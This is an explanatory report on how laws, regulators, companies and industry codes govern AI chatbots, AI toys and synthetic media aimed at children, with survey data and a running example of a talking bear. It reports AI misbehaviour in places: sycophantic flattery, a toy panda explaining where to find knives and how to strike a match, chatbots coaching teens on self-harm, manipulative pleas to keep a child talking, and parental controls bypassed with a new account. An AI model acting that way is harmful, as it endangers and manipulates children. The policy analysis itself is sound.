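# Rules for AI and Synthetic Media Aimed at Children: Who Sets Them and How They Work

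## How children meet generative AI, and who can make rules about it

Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video resembling the work of people. Children encounter it in chatbots, toys that respond to them, stories and videos. "Child-directed AI" refers to the products that companies design or market for children. Children also use many general AI products. A child, or minor, is a person under 18 unless the relevant law sets another age.

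Companies set minimum ages and decide how their AI products behave, legislatures pass laws, public authorities enforce them, and parents and schools decide much of what a child can use. According to UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a set of papers for policymakers and businesses, laws written specifically for chatbots are new and few jurisdictions have them. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, identifies New York and California as leaders among the US states that have such laws.

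### Four kinds of product

General chatbots answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. The non-profit group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and 40% named OpenAI's ChatGPT as the AI tool they use most. Children often use it for homework, but they sometimes bring it other concerns too. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR for *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he has chatbots write practice test questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

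Companion chatbots converse in a human-like way and can keep up a social relationship over many conversations. On Character.AI, a user picks or builds a character with its own personality and talks to it as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. California's legal definition covers systems that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes customer-service bots, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. A chatbot may qualify even if it isn't marketed as a companion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a chatbot bill, treats ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots because they write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. A law on companion chatbots may therefore also cover the program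 a child uses for help with algebra.

AI toys are dolls, robots or stuffed animals that hold open-ended conversations through a built-in or online chatbot. One example in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) is Miko 3, a small robot. Older talking dolls played fixed recordings. The new toys reply to what the child has just said, remember past conversations and simulate feeling, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026).

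The remaining kind is synthetic media for children, meaning audio, images or video that AI generates or substantially alters. A parent might type a child's name and favourite animal into a story app and have a synthetic voice read the story aloud. The voice can be invented, or it can be a voice clone, which copies a real person's voice, such as a grandmother's. Video generators such as Google's Veo turn a typed description into a short film. A child may have no sign that software made the story or film.

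### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model. The model's developer breaks a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict the next token in one passage after another. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the strengths of the model's internal connections. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The developer then trains it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.

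When a child types a message, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. It usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

The model has no stored list of replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to write down, and the reply depends on everything the child has typed so far. A developer can make some kinds of reply much less likely, add filters and test thousands of conversations, but can't read every possible reply in advance the way a publisher can read a whole children's book. These products are hard to regulate largely because a legislature can ban a kind of reply, but no one can certify that it will never occur.

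The later stage of training can inadvertently make a model flatter users and validate what they already think, because it relies on the judgements of people, who tend to favour answers that agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. The California committee cites a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did.

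### How many children use these products

The California committee cites the widely circulated figure that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. The figure comes from a February 2025 report by the Minnesota Attorney General and is now old. Newer surveys cover more ages, and most ask about chatbots in general.

Common Sense Media ran two of these surveys. The March 2026 survey already mentioned asked children whether they had ever used a chatbot. The second, of 1,211 children, appears in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which gives some results by single year of age. Common Sense Media also campaigns for chatbot laws, so an outside check is useful. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) provides one for teenagers, and *Survey shows parents underestimate their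 teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* gives its main results. For younger children, Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* uses parents' reports from May 2025.

| Age | Share using chatbots | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 3% | Parents, 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| 8–10 | 7% | Parents, 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| 11–12 | 15% | Parents, 2025 | Pew Research Center |
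| 9 | 36% | Children, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 11 | 55% | Children, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 13 | 73% | Children, 2026 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 9–12 | 58% | Children, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 13–15 | 71% | Children, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 16–17 | 77% | Children, March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 13–17 | 64% | Teenagers, published February 2026 | *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* |

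The two organisations' figures for teenagers are roughly similar, though Pew's is somewhat lower, perhaps because "use" is narrower than "have ever used". About three in ten teenagers told Pew they use chatbots every day. The highest estimate comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health group. NPR reports that 90% of the 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 in JED's survey had used a chatbot. JED reached them through schools, which may partly explain its higher figure.

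Estimates of chatbot use among children under 13 depend heavily on who is asked. Parents put use at 7% for ages 8 to 10, while more than a third of 9-year-olds say they have used a chatbot. Part of the gap is due to growth in the year or so between the two figures, and part is probably due to parents not knowing, since only 51% of parents in Pew's survey of teenagers thought their own child used chatbots. Either way, many children under 13 use services whose official minimum age is 13.

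Figures for companion chatbots are less reliable. In 2025, 72% of teenagers said they had tried one, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, cautions in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that the number may be slightly high if some of them had ordinary chatbots in mind. Any such confusion may matter less because children use ordinary chatbots for companionship too. Nearly two-thirds of the pupils in JED's survey used AI both for schoolwork and as a companion or when stressed, lonely or anxious.

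The best available figure on AI toys comes from Education Week, which reports that 49% of American parents with children up to age 8 had bought one or were considering it. *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (The Independent, 2026) reports a British poll in which half of children aged 16 and under owned an AI "toy or learning device", but that category included smart tablets. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 41% of the children had used an image or video generator. This figure leaves out children who only watch or listen to synthetic media.

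### How children differ from adult users

Young children more readily treat a talking machine as a person. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, argues that AI toys can blur the line between play and real relationships while children are still learning how social interaction works (Common Sense Media, 2026). Similarly, a quarter of older children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do, and one child wrote "ChatGPT is my friend" in the March survey.

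Adults, too, can find a relationship with a chatbot meaningful while knowing that it is not a person, according to research quoted by the California committee. The difference between children and adults is one of degree, and a "this is AI" notice may do less than its drafters hope at any age.

Children are also less able than adults to judge persuasion. Common Sense Media's (2025) report on companions points out that adolescents are still developing critical thinking and emotional regulation. In the March 2026 survey, only 35% of children rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. The statement is crude, since current models do catch many falsehoods, but a child who accepts it has little reason to check an answer. Sycophancy makes this worse. In the Stanford study, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel after a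 single conversation with a flattering AI. Those results concern people in general, but it seems reasonable to expect at least as strong an effect on a 10-year-old. Surveys of children alone cannot show how much worse they do than adults.

Children use AI differently as they get older. Among those who use it, 42% of 9- to 12-year-olds have asked it about their health or body, compared with 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds. The shares who have asked about feelings and personal problems are 29% and 48%. Common Sense Media's advice also varies by age: no AI toys up to age 5, great caution from 6 to 12, and no companion chatbots before 18. A statute that sets a single cutoff at 18 gives a child learning to read the same protection as one applying to university.

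Some children are more exposed than others of the same age. Of children who use AI daily, 54% feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never use it. JED found that pupils who turn to AI when distressed report poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Neither survey can show whether AI use contributes to the distress or results from it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that early data from other researchers provide evidence for both.

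### Who has power over these products

Legislatures can bind every company that does business in their territory. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, lists options for them, including banning chatbots for children, requiring safety assessments, protecting whistleblowers and giving researchers access to the systems. In the United States, most legislative activity is in the states. Congress could set a national rule that displaces state laws (called preemption), but Levy reports that it has done little so far.

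Regulators and attorneys general enforce the statutes and sometimes fill in their details. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can demand information from companies, and in 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue. Remedies under New York's new chatbot law include money damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

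The developer is the company that builds the AI model, and the operator is the company that offers a product to the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a toy maker that connects a stuffed animal to another company's model is only the operator. The developer controls the training, and the operator controls the minimum age, the character's instructions, the memory and the default settings. Companies can act faster than anyone else on this list. After families sued over harm to teenagers, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. Companies can also set poor rules without outsiders seeing them. Reuters found in 2025 that Meta's internal standards let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors.

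Parents decide what to buy and allow, and can use whatever controls the operator provides, but they cannot change how the model works. Of the children who use AI, 41% say no parent has talked to them about using it safely. Schools set rules for classwork and choose the software on their own devices, which 44% of young AI users use to access AI. Nearly three-quarters of children have heard from school about what they may use AI for in their schoolwork, but only 56% have heard from school about using it safely.

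Children have the least formal power. They choose what to tell a chatbot, and they are often the only people who see its replies. In the March survey, 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult. Oversight that relies on complaints will miss most of these cases.

CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece, compares this division of labour to car safety, in which governments require seat belts, manufacturers fit them, and parents and teachers get children to wear them. The comparison is fair in that no single group can do the whole job, but it works less well for inspection, because an operator can change a chatbot overnight, even long after an inspector has approved it.

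### The laws that recur

Four American state laws come up repeatedly:

- California's SB 243, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) lists among the bills signed that October, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to tell known minors that they are talking to AI.
- California's SB 1119, law since 10 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), builds on it with risk assessments and independent audits.
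- New York's chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans 12 categories of unsafe features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027, as LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, sets out.
- New York's toy law, the subject of King (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, bans toys with built-in AI companions for five years and dates from 24 November 2026.

All four apply only to products that converse, so they do not cover a cartoon made with a video generator or a bedtime story read in a cloned voice.

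## What existing child-protection law covers and what it misses

A six-year-old talks to a stuffed bear. A microphone in the bear records her, the toy maker's servers send the recording to a chatbot, and the bear answers in a friendly synthetic voice. The toy maker also stores some of what she says, so the bear can ask the next morning whether her brother is feeling better.

Similar toys are already on sale. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a $120 stuffed panda told researchers ten places to look for knives in a home and how to strike a match. Its safety filters worked less reliably the longer a conversation went on.

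Most of the older law that applies to the bear covers recording the child. Much less of it covers the bear's replies, and legislators wrote almost none of it with a child's affection for a machine in mind.

### COPPA, step by step

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rules under it and amended them in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Companies have had to comply with most of the amendments since 22 April 2026.

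COPPA protects children under 13. It applies to a commercial online service if the service is "directed to children" or if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. Suspicion doesn't count as actual knowledge. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers factors listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, such as subject matter, animated characters, music, language, advertising, marketing plans, reviews and the ages of users of similar services. A talking bear easily meets this test, so COPPA applies to its maker even if the maker doesn't know a particular user's age.

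The bear's maker may well have bought the chatbot from another company. If that company only processes the girl's speech so that the bear can reply, it can count as a service provider, and the main duties stay with the toy maker. The FTC applied this division of responsibility in a case against Apitor, which sells robot toys for ages 6 to 14. Apitor's app included another company's software, and the FTC alleged that this software collected the location of children using Android devices. Apitor was held to account for the other company's software and settled the case.

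Coverage also depends on the kind of information collected. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, and so does a device's serial number if it can be used to recognise a user over time and across services. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that let software recognise the speaker. A bear that can tell the girl from her brother by voice would probably need a voiceprint. The girl's remark that she is afraid of the dark also becomes personal information once the toy maker stores it with an identifier such as her voice recording.

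Before collecting any of this, the toy maker must tell a parent what it will collect and why, and get the parent's verifiable consent. The parent might sign a form, use a payment card, speak to trained staff by phone or video, or show an identity document that staff match to the parent's face. A company that doesn't share the data with others can instead get consent by email or text message, with a further confirmation step.

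A company does not need consent for simple voice commands if it collects only an audio file, uses it only to answer the child's request, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. A bear that only sings on request might be exempt if the request isn't stored, but the bear in the example stores what the child says, so its maker needs consent.

A toy maker that gives a child's data, including recordings, to a third party for AI training must get the parent's separate consent, because the FTC does not regard such training as integral to a service. A toy maker that trains its own model needs only ordinary consent. It must still describe that use, but the parent may have to accept it together with the toy's other data practices.

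The amended rule also bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. They may keep it only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it, and they must publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. This limit is weaker for a toy marketed for its memory, because its maker can argue that remembering the child is the purpose. Parents can review the data and have it deleted, but the company may then end the service, which could leave the family with an ordinary stuffed toy.

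Suppose the toy maker complies with all of this. The girl's mother consented by video call and refused third-party training, and the company deletes recordings on schedule. The bear can still tell the girl where to find the knives without breaking COPPA, because the rule sets no standard for what a service tells a child and no limit on how attached the child becomes. In 2024 the FTC proposed narrowing some exceptions to parental consent so that companies could not use them to "encourage or prompt use" of a service, but it dropped the proposal from the final rule. The proposal would have restricted only certain uses of data, so a bear could still have begged a child to stay.

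COPPA also applies only when information is collected online. If the chatbot ran entirely inside the bear and no data left the toy, the company would collect little or nothing, and COPPA would have little to govern. That would improve privacy, but it wouldn't make the bear's replies safer.

### Data-protection law in Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's personal data at every age. When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent to use their data, a parent must consent if the child is under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13. Germany has kept 16, France uses 15, and Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, uses 13.

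For the six-year-old's bear, the GDPR imposes many of the same requirements as COPPA. The toy maker needs a legal basis for using her data, must collect no more than it needs for its purpose, and must eventually delete it. A voiceprint used to identify her gets the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data. The company would probably also have to assess the risks before launch, because it is using new technology to process young children's data.

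The GDPR covers a little more of what the bear says. Its fairness and accuracy requirements apply to personal data wherever they appear, including in the bear's replies. If the bear mixes up two children and tells the girl that she has diabetes, her parents can demand a correction. But if it tells her that matches are fun, the accuracy requirement doesn't apply because the sentence contains no personal data.

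Regulators can use data law to stop a whole product. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to minors, and it later fined the company €5 million. Such an order stops a chatbot from working because it can't answer users without processing what they type. But a regulator can only use this remedy when a company has breached data law, and the company can fix the breach without improving the chatbot's replies.

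Britain's Children's Code goes further than COPPA or the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, wrote it under a statutory duty, and companies had to conform from September 2021. Its 15 standards protect everyone under 18 and apply to online services that children are likely to access, even if the company didn't design them for children. The code therefore covers a general chatbot popular with 14-year-olds.

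One standard is specifically about connected toys. The bear's maker should explain clearly how it uses data, both when the parent buys the toy and when they set it up. It should also avoid recording people without their noticing, for instance by adding a light that comes on when the microphone is active. Finally, it should allow for the bear having several users, such as a visiting friend whose parents have not given consent.

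Other standards come closer to addressing attachment. The company should treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration and should not use her data in ways shown to harm her wellbeing. The regulator's guidance also warns against using personal data to keep children engaged. If the toy maker analyses the girl's past conversations to find which phrases stop her from putting the bear down, the regulator has a reason to object under the code. The objection is much weaker if the maker writes an instruction for the bear to plead with every child who says goodbye, because that uses no particular child's data.

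Breaking one of the code's standards is not automatically unlawful, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data-protection law. Like COPPA, the code does little to regulate a toy bear that keeps all its data on the device.

### The EU AI Act: what applies now

The EU's AI Act is the only law in this group that regulates AI specifically. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed parts of it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and reflect the delay.

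| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including exploiting vulnerability due to age |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including some in education |
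| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including toys |

The age-related ban therefore already applies to the bear, and authorities can enforce it. To be banned, an AI system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

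Regulators give fairly extreme examples of banned AI practices. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes an AI toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges likely to cause them significant physical harm. The law firm Wiggin quotes a second example, from the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, of a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The guidelines exclude generally beneficial AI toys, games and learning apps from the bans, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

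A bear that dares the girl to climb onto the roof would break the ban. The panda's list of knives is a harder case because, although the researchers got dangerous information from the toy, a regulator would still have to show that it exploited a child's age and distorted her behaviour. The regulator would not have to prove that the company intended this, because a harmful effect is enough. Ordinary attachment is harder still. A child who prefers her bear to her classmates may be losing something important, but proving significant harm would probably take years of evidence. *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, by 5Rights, a children's rights group that helped shape the guidelines, has an accurate headline, but the legal meaning of "exploit" is narrower than a parent might assume.

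High-risk status would give more protection in the bear's case, because it imposes duties before the sale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and test it, and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. Toys are still covered by these rules after the 2026 changes, though machinery no longer is, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

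Not every AI toy will be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions, and a product must meet both. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product or be such a product itself, and product law must require an outside body to assess the product's conformity. For the bear, toy-safety law determines whether that assessment is required.

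AI can be a safety component even if safety isn't its purpose. The draft guidelines give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, which counts if its failure could cause a carbon monoxide leak. Software that schedules the heating doesn't count, because its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills. Similarly, AI that recommends music in a connected toy would not count, according to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

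The bear's chatbot falls between these examples. Incorrect outputs can count as a failure, and harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. A reply that directs a six-year-old to the knife drawer plausibly endangers her. But the test concerns failures and malfunctions, and a bear that a child becomes deeply attached to is working as its maker intended. The high-risk rules may therefore cover the bear's dangerous advice but not the child's attachment. A bear that infers the girl's mood from her voice could be high-risk for a separate reason, because emotion recognition from biometric data is a listed use, and the rules for listed uses apply from December 2027.

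Two further provisions of the European Union's July regulation soften the rules for toys. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a toy model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A chatbot bear on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay in shops for years. Updates to the online AI model may change the bear's chatbot every few months, and regulators will have to decide which updates count as a significant design change. The second provision lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

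### What the United Nations asks of states

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified, though the United States has only signed it. In 2021 the committee published General Comment No. 25, its interpretation of how the convention applies to digital technology. It addresses governments, so a toy maker has no direct duties under it.

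The committee asks states to make children's best interests a primary consideration in regulating digital services, and to consult children when writing the rules. It says states should require companies to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results. It also asks states to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes and to give children a practical way to complain and obtain a remedy.

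Several of the general comment's requests fit the bear closely, although the comment was published before ChatGPT. The committee wants states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. For the youngest children, it asks that digital devices not replace personal contact with other children or with parents and carers. Of all these texts, the comment is the clearest that a child's emotional life needs protection, but it is also the hardest to enforce. General comments are authoritative interpretations but are not binding in themselves, so a country that ignores this one faces criticism at most.

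General Comment No. 25 defends children's access to information, play and free expression, so it doesn't support keeping them away from technology altogether. It also asks that protection change as children mature. A government could cite it to support strict limits on an AI teddy bear for a six-year-old, and also to oppose treating a 17-year-old the same way.

### The case that consumer law is enough

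One objection to new laws for children's AI is that consumer-protection law already covers most of the bad behaviour. American law bans unfair or deceptive business practices without mentioning any technology, so the FTC can apply it to new products. EU law has a similar ban, which takes account of consumers who are vulnerable because of their age.

The FTC's case over the video game Genshin Impact combined COPPA claims with claims that the game misled players about odds and hid how much real money minors were spending. The settlement imposed a $20 million penalty and barred sales of loot boxes (paid random prizes) to children under 16 without a parent's consent, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. Consumer law thus protected 14-year-olds, whom COPPA doesn't cover. The FTC has also acted against Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, alleging that its operator sent users messages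 from fake "people", so a company that uses an invented friend to take a child's money already faces legal risk.

The argument holds up well in several versions of the bear example. If the manufacturer promises safe, child-friendly conversation on the box and the bear lists places to find knives, the FTC has a straightforward deception case. Without such a promise, the FTC can try to show that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Parents can't avoid a reply they can't foresee, so the requirement that the injury be unavoidable looks easy to meet. If the bear tells the girl to ask her father for a new costume, it violates EU law, which bans outright any direct appeal to children to buy things or to persuade adults to buy for them.

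Suppose a talking AI bear tells a girl, "I'll be sad if you go." If it says this as a free trial runs out, regulators can treat it as a sales tactic. If it merely keeps her talking for another hour, American law offers much less protection. Deception must concern something likely to affect a consumer's choices about the product, and the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness mostly excludes emotional harm. European law is somewhat stronger here because the European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision that a company can unfairly distort.

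The other weakness of consumer law is that it mostly works after the sale, one company at a time. It gives toy makers no standard to look up for how a talking bear should respond to a frightened child, and a careless maker can sell thousands of bears before an investigation ends. Opponents of new laws are right that legislatures don't need to write new bans on lying to children or pressuring them to buy. But general consumer law does less to set standards in advance for how products talk to children, and it is weakest on children's attachment to those products.

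### The gaps that remain

American teenagers lose COPPA's protection at 13, although about two-thirds of them use chatbots. Congress has been trying to change this. In June 2026 the House passed a package on privacy and safety for children and teenagers by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless". A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

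The FTC has confirmed that a service isn't directed to children merely because its content is suitable for them. If a six-year-old talks to a general chatbot on her mother's phone, COPPA applies only if the operator actually knows that a child is using it. Even if she tells the chatbot her age, the rule doesn't spell out whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. An operator that avoids finding out users' ages may therefore have fewer duties than one that checks.

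The table sets out how far each body of law reaches.

| Gap | COPPA | GDPR and Britain's Children's Code | EU AI Act | Consumer-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated speech | No standard for replies | Reach personal data in a reply, but set no general standard for content | Bans exploitation likely to cause significant harm; high-risk duties may apply to some toys from August 2028 | Reaches false safety claims, sales pressure and perhaps dangerous advice, case by case |
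| Emotional attachment | No rule | Code discourages using a child's data to prolong use | Ban applies only with distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Strongest where attachment helps to sell something; weak otherwise, especially in the US |
| Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | No protection | Both apply; parental consent ends between 13 and 16 | Ban can apply | Applies |
| General products not "directed to" children | Applies only with actual knowledge of a child under 13 | GDPR applies; Code applies if children are likely to use the service | Ban applies; toy rules don't | Applies |

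## Company policies, industry codes and technical standards

Where the law sets no standard for what a chatbot tells a child, the company that offers the chatbot sets its own. It may do so alone, through a policy it can change at any time. Companies also join shared schemes, such as certification programmes and technical standards, in which an outside body writes the rules or checks compliance. Under co-regulation, a law requires industry to draft detailed rules, which a public body then approves and enforces. Australia has used co-regulation for companion chatbots.

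### Companies' own policies

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. The day before the announcement, two US senators had also introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

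Character.AI had already tried a milder policy in late 2024, when it gave teenagers a more restricted version of its model. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, later spent 50 hours chatting through accounts registered to children and logged 669 harmful interactions, on average more than one every five minutes.

The ban could work only if the company knew who was under 18. Child-safety advocates praised it, but its announcement also raised questions about how the company would verify ages (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, later reported that Character.AI had relied mainly on users stating their own age, and that it brought in stronger checks for Australian users in early 2026. Ending the chats suddenly also carried a risk. A bioethics professor at UC Berkeley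 warned that some teenagers might be susceptible to self-harm when they lost their chatbots, and asked California to issue a public service announcement (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

OpenAI changed its policy after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. It promised that ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. It also announced parental controls and software to estimate users' ages. Earlier in August, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published a test of ChatGPT using prompts a troubled 13-year-old might write, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. When the parental controls arrived in September, a Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

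Meta's internal rules became public because Reuters obtained them. The document ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed romantic conversations with children but ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so Meta had evidently chosen that limit deliberately. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

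Two weeks later, Meta promised to train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could offer a new version with parental controls. The suspension did not cover Meta's general assistant, although Common Sense Media had found in August 2025 that the assistant sometimes coached teen accounts on self-harm and eating disorders.

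In 2025 Google opened Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts and promised extra content filters. That September, Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teenage versions high risk because they appeared to be the adult product with some safety features added. In January 2026 it reported that Kids Mode in xAI's chatbot, Grok, let through sexual and violent material and that xAI did not verify ages.

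Campaign groups ran most of these tests and often chose prompts likely to produce harmful replies, so the results can't show how often an ordinary child gets one. The companies have also released newer models since. Still, outsiders with a few test accounts found serious failures that the companies had missed or tolerated.

### Safe harbours, advertising codes and technical standards

COPPA lets industry groups run compliance programmes called safe harbours. A group writes guidelines that protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule, and the FTC decides whether to approve them after public comment. The group must review each member's practices at least once a year and discipline members that break the guidelines. In return, the FTC treats a member that follows the guidelines as complying with COPPA. kidSAFE, PRIVO and the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which also rates video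 games, run such programmes.

Members pay the organisation that certifies them, which gives it a reason to be lenient. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which ran a safe harbour along with other privacy seals, had skipped its promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases. Another safe harbour, Aristotle, withdrew in 2021 after the FTC warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The 2025 amendments to the COPPA rule require each programme to publish a list of its members and report more to the FTC. Safe harbours certify only a product's privacy practices, so certification doesn't cover what an AI product says to children.

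The advertising industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974 to write and apply guidelines on advertising to children. CARU now also runs a COPPA safe harbour. In May 2024 it warned companies that its guidelines apply to advertising that uses AI. For example, advertisers should not use generated images to exaggerate what a toy can do, or use chatbots to convince children that they are friends with a brand's mascot. In 2025 CARU published a broader list of generative AI's risks to children, including harm to their mental health and development.

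CARU looks for violations itself and asks companies to fix them. It can't fine a company or take its product off the market, but it can refer the case to the FTC if the company refuses to make the changes. In 2024 CARU found that KidGeni, an AI art generator for children, had broken COPPA and CARU's privacy guidelines.

Technical standards are specifications or procedures that engineers can follow. In 2021 IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard for age-appropriate digital services, using principles from 5Rights. A company following the standard checks whether children use its service, assesses the risks to them, writes terms they can understand and records its decisions. But the standard covers the design process, so a company could complete every step and still release a chatbot that flatters children.

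Standards for connected toys mostly concern security. ETSI, a European standards body, has one for household devices that rules out shared default passwords and requires a way for people to report security flaws. Following such a standard is usually voluntary, but if the European Commission lists it under a law, regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. In January 2025 the Commission listed a privacy standard for connected devices, including toys. It withheld the presumption for toys' access controls because the standard did not ensure that a parent would be in charge of them. These standards make it harder for a stranger to listen in through a toy, but they don't cover what the toy says.

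### Australia's registered codes

Australia's Online Safety Act, in force since January 2022, gives industry the first chance to write the rules. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asks industry associations to draft a code. If the code provides "appropriate community safeguards", she can register it, which makes it legally enforceable. If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard herself. In 2023 she rejected two industry drafts on illegal material and later replaced them with her own standards.

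The codes that cover companion chatbots deal with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography, high-impact violence and content that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* gives most of the dates in their history:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | The Commissioner asks five industry associations to draft codes |
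| October–November 2024 | The associations consult the public for a month |
| February–March 2025 | They submit eight draft codes |
| April 2025 | The Commissioner says the drafts don't give enough protection |
| 20 May 2025 | The associations submit revised drafts |
| 27 June 2025 | She registers codes for search engines, web hosts and internet providers |
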